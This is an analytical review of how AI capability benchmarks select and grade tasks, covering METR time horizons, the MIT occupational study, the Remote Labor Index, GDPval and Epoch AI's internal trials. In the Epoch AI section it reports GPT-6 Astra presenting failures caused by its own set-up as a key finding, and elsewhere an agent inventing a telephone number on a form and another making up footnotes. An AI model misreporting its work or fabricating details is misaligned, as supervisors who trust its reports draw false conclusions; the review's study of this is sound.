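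A bad explanation doesn't affect anyone's score, so these figures don't mean that nearly three-quarters of the exam is broken. The models' results give a better idea of the damage. GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52% on the text questions whose wording or answer had been corrected, and from 33% to 43% on all the text questions. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the corrected ones must make up about a quarter of the text questions, because a gain of 38 points on them raised the overall score by 10 points. The figures for most of the other models give nearly the same share.

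*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found a lower but still serious error rate in physics. Its researchers closely examined 99 questions that required several steps of reasoning, and the official answers to 16 were incorrect or physically impossible. Some other questions were badly posed, including three about imaginary universes whose rules were too vague to determine an answer.

These errors limit how high a model can score. Suppose a model answered every sound question correctly and got 20% on the faulty quarter, about what the best model in the audit got before the corrections. It would score roughly 80% on the original exam, so a score of 65% is about 15 points below the practical ceiling rather than 35.

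However, the corrections hardly affected the ranking. All seven models for which Zhai and colleagues give results gained between 8 and 12 points, and their order stayed the same apart from two that had been tied. The result calls for some caution, because the models' own answers helped to identify the faulty questions and several of the auditors work for Alibaba's Qwen team, whose model was one of the seven. But it is what we would expect if wrong answer keys lower the scores of all good models about equally. Such errors make the exam a poor measure of how much models know, but they affect comparisons between models less.

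Other designs offer more protection against mistaking a broken task for a hard one, because people have already completed the tasks. At least two people have finished each game in ARC-AGI-3, so none of the games is impossible. Agents' Last Exam uses projects that experts had completed before submitting them, and reviewers then checked that the scoring was neither impossibly strict nor too lenient.

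Humanity's Last Exam filtered out questions that 2024 models could answer, which lowered those models' scores. Part of the early rise in scores would therefore have happened even if newer models had been no better. This matters less for comparisons among 2026 models, since none of them was used in the filtering. ARC-AGI-3 screened its games with people and random button-pressing, so its screening doesn't put particular models at a disadvantage.

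### The case for hard benchmarks, and a reply

Low launch scores are weak evidence of lasting limits, but the main argument for spending millions of dollars on hard benchmarks is that they give early warning of new capabilities. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 barely moved for years while language models grew larger, then shot up in late 2024 with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Useful coding agents followed within about a year. An easier test might already have been saturated, leaving no room for scores to rise.

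A benchmark can still be informative after it stops being hard. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at Epoch AI, designed MirrorCode to be very difficult. An AI system has to rebuild a program from its documentation and by experimenting with the finished program, without seeing the source code. Models could do many of the tasks before he released the benchmark. One of these tasks was to rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines that converts text into web pages, which he guesses would take an experienced engineer several weeks. Burnham thinks that even a benchmark on which models score 100% on release day is useful, because people otherwise have only a vague impression of how far AI has come.

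Hard tests also reveal differences between models that easier tests miss. On ARC-AGI-2, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7%, so a buyer who saw only that test would think them about equally good. On the newer ARC-AGI-3, they scored 72.4% and 2.6%. Memory features may account for some of this gap, but ARC Prize's list doesn't give the set-up for each score.

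The same pair of models also illustrates the main objection, that companies can raise a benchmark score by training on similar tasks without improving general ability to the same extent. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how this could work for the earlier puzzles. A developer has a model invent and solve thousands of puzzles in the same style, trains it on the solutions that a program confirms as correct, and repeats the process. The hidden test puzzles can stay secret throughout. The foundation believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the puzzles used numbers in place of colours and the prompt didn't explain the code. The model's reasoning still translated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the code ARC puzzles use.

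Specialised systems provide similar evidence. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on a public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. In May 2025, much larger general-purpose models had scored 3% or less on the benchmark. The leaderboard uses a different set of puzzles, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. The small model is better at these puzzles, but few people would consider it generally more capable than OpenAI's o3.

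The foundation tried to prevent this in ARC-AGI-3 by making the hidden games harder than the public ones, with different mechanics. That makes narrow training a less likely explanation for the later scores, though a company could still train its models on a wide variety of invented games. Burnham acknowledges that if scores on two unrelated hidden tests rose together, it would look like growing general ability but might only mean that a company had bought training exercises that happened to resemble both.

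Fresh tasks help to separate the two explanations, and OpenAI tried some in cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that those flaws might have been in the model's training data, so it built a second test from flaws of the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on the new test, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Some of the drop may come from the newer flaws being harder to exploit, so we can't put all of it down to training. The perfect score on the old test probably exaggerated what GPT-6 Astra could do with unfamiliar flaws. But the progress between the two models was real, because the score rose sevenfold on flaws too recent to have featured much in either model's training.

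## Tests of how success falls as tasks get longer

Most hard benchmarks contain tasks near the limit of what current models can do, so their scores cover only a small part of the curve relating success to difficulty. To measure the rest, evaluators need tasks that range from very easy to very hard, and a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on which models fail. METR and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have each tried this, measuring difficulty by how long a task takes a person. METR found that success falls steeply as tasks get longer, while the MIT group found only a slight fall. The steeper the fall, the more a test maker can change a score by picking longer tasks.

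### METR's time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks for METR, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from a second or two to about 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script (a file of commands) from four file names. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster.

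After METR had timed professionals on most of the tasks, models released between 2019 and 2025 tried each one about eight times, and a program scored the results. For each model, the researchers fitted this curve:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))).

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope of the curve. The fitting procedure picks the h and β that best match the model's record of successes and failures. The curve is the one used in item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. Because of the logarithm, going from six minutes to an hour counts as the same step as going from one hour to ten.

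A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long a model works alone, and models usually finish much faster than people do. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task, because a thousand people could divide them up. A typical long task would be debugging a complicated system in which each repair reveals a new problem.

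Horizons rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. Over those six years, the horizon of the leading models doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and estimated that horizons had doubled faster since 2024, every 89 days, compared with 109 days on the old collection. Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months for METR's November 2026 update.

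### How far to trust the numbers

The trend is much more certain than the horizon of any one model. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take that estimate literally. The collection had few tasks that long, and for many of those METR had only a guess at how long they would take a human. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues have since added much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

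*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much METR's results depend on its figures for how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and taking the failed ones into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If all the human times were wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. The trend holds despite errors like this because they raise or lower all the models' horizons together. It wouldn't hold if METR had given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

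The human times also make it risky to compare a model's horizon with a person's working day. METR paid its human testers to spend up to eight hours on a task, but when Kwa and colleagues calculated the testers' horizon in the same way as a model's, it was about an hour and a half. The researchers think this figure is too low, because the pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early. So a model with a three-hour horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable as the testers.

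Some critics object to the choice of tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Most of the 14 were in cybersecurity and machine learning, which companies train their models on for commercial reasons. METR's larger collection has made the estimates less dependent on a few tasks, but it still consists mainly of the same kinds of work. Headroom selection may also affect the estimates, but its effect is hard to measure.

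Fithian found that length has almost no bearing on difficulty for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, and concludes that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Kwa and colleagues estimated horizons of about 9 minutes for a version of GPT-4 from late 2023 and 29 minutes for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from a year later. Both horizons are within the 2-to-30-minute range, so part of the growth in that year may have been unusually easy to achieve.

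### The MIT study of occupational tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks in each occupation. GPT-5 wrote a realistic example of each task in about 150 words. The researchers collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers, without knowing that AI had written them, and estimated how long the task would take a person. The July 2026 version covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

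The scale ran from 1 to 9. A 7 meant the answer was just good enough for a manager to use without edits, an 8 meant it matched the work of an average employee, and a 9 meant it was better. If 7 or more counts as success, the models succeeded in 60% of cases. They scored 8 or more in 49.7% of cases and 9 in 27%.

Mertens and colleagues also fitted a logistic curve. It is easiest to write in terms of the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

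log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes).

We can check that minutes are the right unit by applying the formula to the median task, which takes 2.75 hours. With time in minutes, the formula gives a success rate of 60%, the same as the overall average, but with time in hours it gives 71%. Using minutes, it predicts a success rate of 63% for a one-hour task and 57% for a ten-hour task.

| | Kwa and colleagues | Mertens and colleagues |
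|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 software and research tasks | 6,648 text-based tasks from many occupations |
| Source of human times | Mostly timed attempts by people new to the task | Estimates by people who know the occupation |
| Meaning of success | Passing an automatic test | A rating of 7 or more out of 9 |
| Change in log-odds when a task is ten times as long | −1.08 | −0.27 |
| Resulting success rate, starting from 60% | 34% | 53% |

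The figure of −1.08 comes from Mertens and colleagues, who refitted METR's data. METR's curves for single models are steeper. Kwa and colleagues found that a model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times out of five, is four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. Moving from 50% to 80% success raises the log-odds by 1.39. If that takes a fivefold reduction in length (0.70 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), the slope is about −2. A model with that slope and a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed at 12% of ten-hour tasks.

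### Why the slopes differ

METR's collection includes tasks that take only seconds, and models almost always succeed at them. The MIT study has no tasks that short. But when Mertens and colleagues left the shortest tasks out of METR's data, the slope only changed from −1.08 to −0.99.

The mixture of occupations doesn't explain much either. In about half of the 22 groups of occupations, success didn't fall measurably as tasks got longer, and the steepest slope, for personal care and service, was −0.39. The slope for computer and mathematical occupations was −0.29, close to the average. If software work made METR's curve steep, we would expect a much steeper slope for these occupations.

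Grading probably matters more. METR's programs check whether the code works, and one serious bug can fail a ten-hour task. A person rating a report may miss an error or decide that a manager would accept it. The low standard of "minimally sufficient" doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the slope was no steeper at the highest standard (−0.21). Inconsistent ratings could be part of the reason. Suppose that real success falls from 90% on short tasks to 50% on long ones, but 30% of the ratings are no better than coin flips. The recorded rate would then fall only from 78% to 50%. In the MIT data, a task's length hardly helps to predict its rating.

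Mertens and colleagues also chose and presented their tasks in ways that suit language models. They used GPT-4 to keep only tasks where AI would save a worker at least 10% of the time, which left 11,768 of 18,786. GPT-5 then checked that each written example could be answered in text and contained all the necessary information. Removing tasks that AI can't help with raises the average success rate, and if it removes a larger share of the long tasks, it also makes success fall less steeply with length. Putting all the information in the prompt may matter even more, because much of a ten-hour job can consist of finding documents, opening files and asking colleagues. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that they left out such activities. They point out that the 700-word limit would, if anything, have hurt the models on long tasks, but most answers were well below it.

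The two groups also timed people differently. METR's contractors worked on unfamiliar code, and on a few problems from METR's own software they took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. One problem, which called for simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer under five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. The models failed all 30 attempts at it. This suggests that a contractor's time is a better guide than a maintainer's to how hard a task is for a model.

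Familiarity with the work can also change the slope. For tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, Kwa and colleagues compared the times METR's contractors took with the benchmark makers' estimates for engineers who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. The makers put the easiest tasks at about 4 minutes and a harder group at about two hours, a thirtyfold difference. The contractors averaged 33 minutes on the easy tasks and 132 minutes on the harder ones, a fourfold difference. If all of METR's times were stretched in the same way, the same fall in success would be spread over a wider range of times, and the slope would flatten from −1.08 to about −0.44. The comparison used only six tasks, so it is no more than a hint. Mertens and colleagues calculated that random errors in their raters' time estimates would have to be implausibly large to explain the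 gap, but this doesn't cover systematic stretching of this kind.

The flat curve is therefore some evidence that the length of the original job makes little difference when somebody has already gathered the information and a short text is enough. It is poor evidence that the models could do ten-hour jobs nearly as well as one-hour jobs.

### Sudden waves and rising tides

The title of the MIT study refers to two ways progress might reach workers. If the curve is steep, models fail at nearly all tasks of a given length until their horizon gets close to that length, and soon afterwards they succeed at nearly all of them. People who do that work experience the change as a crashing wave. If the curve is flat, an improvement raises success a little on tasks of every length, like a rising tide.

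The METR and MIT results imply different times for models to improve from a 12% chance of success on a ten-hour task to 88%. With METR's slope of about −2, the horizon has to grow a hundredfold, from 1 hour to 100. This takes 3.8 years at the long-run doubling time of 207 days, or 1.6 years at the 89-day doubling time that METR estimated for the period since 2024. In the MIT data, the odds of success for the leading models grew by about 50% a year, and at that pace the same improvement would take nearly ten years.

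Yet the MIT study seems to find faster progress than METR when progress is measured by doubling time. The length of task at which the leading models reach a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. The doubling time is this short because success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, so a small rise in success rates across all lengths greatly increases the length at which models reach a given rate. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

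A time horizon can also be misleading when the curve is flat. In the MIT study, average success stays somewhere near 60% whatever the length of the task. The average curve therefore falls to 50% only at about 100 hours, which sounds extraordinary for models from 2023 to 2025, and reaches 80% only for tasks of under three seconds, far shorter than nearly all the tasks in the data.

The curves for single models were mostly flat too, so averaging strong and weak models doesn't fully explain the flat overall curve. Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks. Models with more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, did better than smaller ones mainly on short tasks. Mertens and colleagues suggest that success on long tasks may need extra training in how to combine the steps.

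A whole occupation may change gradually even if METR's curve is steep, because most jobs mix tasks of a few minutes with projects of several weeks. As horizons grow, the short tasks become feasible first and the long ones years later, so an employer would see a series of small changes. Someone who works almost entirely on three-hour programming tasks would see a much more abrupt change.

### A constant risk of failure

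The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that a simple assumption might explain the shape of METR's curves. Suppose a model runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of human work that a task requires. Its chance of success then halves with each further horizon length, just as a radioactive substance halves with each half-life:

probability of success = 0.5^(t / h).

A model with a one-hour horizon would succeed at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Under the same equation, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. An employer who needed 99% reliability from a model with a ten-hour horizon could only give it tasks of up to about nine minutes.

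METR's results don't fit Ord's constant-risk model very well. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while a constant risk would make them about three times shorter. GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a similar gap. On the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that its horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Given that 50% horizon, Ord's model would predict an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. So GPT-5 fails at short tasks more often than a constant risk implies, given how well it does on long ones.

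These ratios are not exact, because METR reads both horizons from the same fitted curve. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a model that does better on very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

The results on individual tasks are stronger evidence against the idea, because they don't depend on a fitted curve. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time and failed another third every time. METR usually runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had the same risk of failure per minute on all of these tasks, it would pass all six attempts on at most about one task in 15. So tasks of the same length must differ greatly in how risky they are for the model. This could also explain why success falls more slowly than Ord's equation predicts, even if the risk within each task is constant. The riskiest tasks account for most of the early failures,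 and the safer ones keep the average success rate up at longer lengths.

Another weakness is the assumption that any mistake makes the whole attempt fail. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts and found that in 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures, the model had got stuck repeating an action that didn't work. This happened in only 2 of 32 failures for o1, a later OpenAI model. A model that notices its mistakes and tries something else can make many in a long task and still finish it.

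The MIT data rule out the constant-risk model for the kind of task they cover. Given a 63% success rate on one-hour tasks, the model predicts 1% on ten-hour tasks, whereas the curve fitted to the data gives 57%. METR's data still support Ord's main practical point, that AI systems perform reliably only on much shorter tasks than the headline horizon suggests. Nobody knows how much shorter the tasks must be for a 99% success rate. METR estimates that measuring this would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken.

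### Messy tasks and other domains

Length is only one thing that makes a task hard. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, including whether a mistake can be undone, whether the situation changes while the model works, and whether the instructions leave out part of how the work will be judged. The average task had about 3 of the 16, and none had more than 8. The researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each additional kind of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted.

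Critics objected that no model at the time succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which suggests that the headline time horizons apply only to tidy work. METR replied that models were improving at similar rates on both halves. Among tasks of under an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points in each half between January 2023 and May 2025. The best models must therefore have succeeded at at least 40% of the short, messy tasks by then. Messy tasks also tend to be longer, so their length explains part of the low score on the messier half.

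METR's reply is convincing for the tasks it tested, where messiness seems to have delayed progress without stopping it. But METR had no tasks as messy as writing a research paper, so the result can't be extended to that kind of work. The researchers may also have overestimated how much messiness matters in general, because they chose what to rate by looking for features that seemed to give current models trouble.

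One small experiment shows how hard it is to guess which features those are. The researchers took a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of documents, replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones, and removed a hint about which report to look in. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions had mentioned the "AR report", but the file was named "ARA report". With the hint, o1 often searched for the exact words, found nothing and guessed. Without it, o1 searched more widely.

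A change of domain can make a larger difference than length or messiness. Horizons for screen work were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, while METR found horizons in mathematics similar to those in software. The trends in other domains were also roughly exponential. If horizons for screen work doubled every seven months, they would take three to four years to reach today's software horizons. Horizons computed from records of how people use Claude also differ, because the users choose the tasks.

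All these comparisons rely on work that evaluators know how to score. In a follow-up study, METR found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, one of the judgment tasks that METR added in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The training that has greatly improved models' coding and mathematics is harder to apply to work whose quality nobody can judge quickly.

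## Trials on work that was not chosen to suit AI

For their tests, METR wrote tasks that a program could score, and the MIT group kept tasks that a short text could answer. Other evaluators have started from work that a client had already paid for or that an organisation needed anyway. Such work should give a better idea of what an employer would get from AI. But the evaluators still had to choose which work to use, and they left out whatever they couldn't give to an AI or judge afterwards.

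### Freelance projects that clients had paid for

In October 2025, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) hired 358 experienced freelancers through the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work, for $41 each on average. Most of the projects came from these samples. Each project has a brief, the files needed for the job and the finished product. One brief asks for a 3D model of a client's engagement ring with a differently cut stone, and photorealistic pictures of it. The median project took its freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

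Trained reviewers compared each AI product with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on six projects, or 2.5% of the total. Those six were cheaper than average and made up only 1.2% of the value of all the work. Many of the failures were crude, such as corrupt files, childish drawings, and videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. In the ring project, according to Scale AI, one agent ignored the client's picture and sent two new images of rings that didn't match each other.

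Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires a team, a conversation with the client or physical presence. Agents would probably have done badly at much of that work, so leaving it out raises the score, but other exclusions lower it. The reviewers' web-based viewer couldn't run desktop programs, which ruled out some of the software work that AI does best. Mazeika and colleagues also dropped content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. This is headroom selection, applied to whole categories rather than to individual projects that models had solved.

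Excluding writing projects could matter a lot when scores are this low. Suppose writing made up a tenth of all freelance projects and agents would have succeeded on 80% of those projects. The launch score would then have been about 10% (0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 80%) instead of 2.5%.

The index is also limited to projects that a professional had completed successfully, so the human score is 100% by definition. A second freelancer with the same brief might well have failed some of them, but nobody has measured how often.

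The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the highest score so far, 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, along with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. In July, a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), had put Fable 5 at 16.1%, based on the 218 projects tested before US export controls interrupted the trial. Even if the model had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%. Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, has no results for newer models such as Fable 5.2.

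Part of this rise comes from a better set-up. At launch, agents could spend up to $30 on a project but spent $2.34 on average, and many sessions ended after an hour. The newer models had up to 24 hours, a budget of $50 ($150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run), more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it judged the result good enough. Without a run of the 2025 models under these conditions, we can't tell how much of the rise came from better models. But Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 in much the same set-up, so the models must have improved a good deal. Scale AI concluded from the launch results that the data did not support fears of imminent, widespread automation. That fairly described the 2025 agents, but within nine months the top score was six times as high.

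The new results also bear on the disagreement about task length. The Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects took people longer, and if anything rose slightly. This is closer to the nearly flat curve that Mertens and colleagues found than to METR's steep one. A model can fail to transcribe a piece of music that a professional transcribes quickly, yet finish in minutes coding that would take a person hours. The projects in this collection differ so much in kind that the variety may hide any effect of length within each kind.

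### GDPval and the experts' own assignments

OpenAI's GDPval, published in autumn 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks based on their actual work, and OpenAI designed the test so that other experts would compare a model's work with a human's. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the experts by February 2026.

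The same model scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The two results are compatible because the tests cover different work. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as mostly writing, web searches and administrative tasks, whereas their own collection contains a lot of video, architecture and product design. Someone who knew only one of the figures would badly misjudge what GPT-5.2 could do.

More recent GDPval scores come from Mercor, a company that sells AI evaluations and training data. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, by its chief executive, Foody (2026), describes how the company evaluates and trains models for AI laboratories and other companies. Mercor reports each model's score on the public tasks and on its own private, extended version of the benchmark.

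| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

An AI judge awards these scores, so 86% doesn't mean that a model beats human experts 86% of the time. Fable 5 comes last on the public tasks and first on the private ones. If Mercor's private tasks were simply harder, all the scores would fall, but we wouldn't expect the last model to become the first. A more likely explanation is that some developers trained their models on tasks resembling the public ones, although the private version may also contain a different mix of work. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that private tests are better, so it would be useful for somebody else to repeat the comparison.

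Epoch AI's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and Mercor's APEX-Agents. Brand and Burnham expect AI systems that score higher on these benchmarks to be more useful. But they object that the tasks are well defined and come with most of the context a worker would normally have to find, so even a very high score would not show that AI can do a whole job. This objection to GDPval is convincing, and it applies almost as much to the Remote Labor Index, because Mazeika and colleagues kept a project only if its brief and files contained everything needed to complete it.

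### Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own work

In February 2026, the Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI to do three parts of his job. He chose tasks that mattered in his work and that he expected to be relatively difficult for AI, which made failure more likely. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each and counted a result as a success only if he would use it himself.

The first task was to rebuild the website for an economic model with more than forty adjustable parameters. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, quickly produced a working site, but many of its predictions were far from the official ones. For the second task, Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 the results of a forecasting survey and asked for an article. The first draft had no graphs and left out some of the survey's questions. Ho made about forty comments over two rounds, but so many small errors remained that he would have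 preferred to start again.

The third task is to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and newsletter, which is tedious and takes Ho about two hours. Claude's browser extension had trouble copying and pasting the text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, copied the main text into the newsletter but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the result to more than ten thousand subscribers.

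Ho estimated that AI would have an even chance of succeeding on its first try by late 2027 for the website, mid-2028 for the publishing and around the end of 2028 for the article. Though he finds the article a lot easier than the website, he expected AI companies to make faster progress on code because it earns more money and its quality is easier to measure.

In October 2026, Hong and colleagues expanded this into a set of eleven tasks from Epoch AI's regular work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. They judged the results by the standards they would apply to an employee, using a list of requirements for each task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Neither did well enough on any task for Epoch AI to hand that task over to it.

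One of the tasks was to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text each model could produce, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models, although its own set-up had caused them. A program that checked only whether the experiment ran and the report stated some findings would have passed this work, and a supervisor who trusted the report would have drawn a false conclusion.

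Hong and colleagues' score of 65% depends heavily on the scoring rule. The same work would have scored 0% under the all-or-nothing rule of the Remote Labor Index. Neither number measures how much labour AI would save an employer. A draft that meets most requirements can be a useful start, but it can also take longer to check and repair than to write afresh, as Ho found with his article.

The selection of tasks also partly explains why AI succeeded at none of them. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. With the chart task included, the headline result would have been that AI could do one task in twelve.

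On the tasks that remained, Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work that calls for judgment. Models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. When Fable 5.1 designed a graphic, it had many examples of Epoch AI's style to follow, but it included so much information that the result was hard to read. An Epoch AI designer given the same task produced a clean, simple chart.

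Eleven tasks are too few to support strong conclusions about office work in general. Even if they were a random sample, a model that could do 24% of office tasks would still fail all eleven about one time in twenty (0.76^11). The complete failure at Epoch AI is therefore compatible with the 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, although it sounds much worse.

### A few long tasks, with human help

Evaluators testing AI on work that takes days may be able to run only one attempt. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that such trials are still worth running. An open-world evaluation gives an agent one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting with live services or customers. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. Researchers then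 read the record of what the agent did instead of relying on a single score.

For their own trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the bureaucracy, such as security certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's questionnaires, than in the programming. The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later.

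People stepped in five times. Four of these interventions were due to Apple's rules or a software crash. Kapoor and colleagues count only the other one against the agent, which had lost track of login details they had given it earlier. The whole trial cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on making and submitting the app and the rest on checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being asked, the agent found a cheaper way of checking that cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

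The record also showed that the agent invented a telephone number when Apple's form required one, a fact that the successful outcome would have hidden. The published app has a sound switch that does nothing, but Apple's reviewers still accepted the app.

This trial shows that an agent can get an app through the process, but it gives hardly any evidence of how often an agent would succeed. Even an agent with a success rate of only 5% would sometimes succeed on a single attempt. Three successes out of three would be better evidence, but the true rate could still plausibly be as low as 37%, since an agent with that rate would succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such trials can't rank models, because one model's results may vary more from run to run than two models differ from each other. They see the trials mainly as an early warning of what may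 soon become common. For instance, they warned Apple that agents might flood the store with apps.

The choice of task affects the conclusions here too. Kapoor and colleagues look for tasks that an agent could in theory complete with the tools it has, and they deliberately asked for a simple app. They also had to judge which human help to disregard. For example, they did not blame the agent for the crash, but an employer would still have had to send someone to fix it.

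### Duties that workers want to hand over

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) based the tasks in *JobBench* on duties that workers would like to hand over to AI. They started from a survey in which more than 1,500 people rated, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted to hand over each duty of their own occupation. They kept duties that scored above 3, in occupations with large total wages, and worked with experts and AI tools to turn them into 130 tasks. This differs from ordinary user selection because people may want to be rid of a duty without believing that AI does it well.

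Reporters, for example, most wanted help with checking facts against sources. GDPval's task for reporters is to produce an edited article from a packet of sources. The JobBench task is to compare water-quality records from several years with federal guidance and health data, and to work out which communities are at risk. This leaves more of the difficult work to the agent, although Li and colleagues still supply most of the files and wrote some of them specially for the test.

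The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7 working in Claude Code, scored 45.9% on the harder half of the tasks in May 2026. No model outside the Claude and GPT families scored above 19%. Each task has about 36 yes-or-no criteria, grouped into chains that follow an expert's reasoning. An agent gets credit for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it, so a correct conclusion that rests on a mistaken step earns nothing.

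Li and colleagues also filtered their tasks in the opposite direction from the makers of the hardest benchmarks. They ran several agents on each candidate task and kept it only if the agents together met more than 90% of its requirements. This removes faulty tasks, but it also removes any task in which several steps are beyond every current agent. Nearly every requirement in the remaining tasks had been met by at least one agent, so the low scores must come mostly from agents failing to get everything right in the same attempt. Without this filter, scores would probably have been lower.

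### What evaluators can afford to grade

Judging real work takes time. Reviewers for the Remote Labor Index spend about 11 minutes on each comparison, and two or three reviewers judge each project, so evaluating one agent on all 240 projects takes roughly 90 to 140 hours of skilled labour. Li and colleagues use an AI judge, which grades a full run of JobBench for less than $2. This difference in cost explains much of grading selection, because evaluators who want to test every new model prefer work that a machine can mark.

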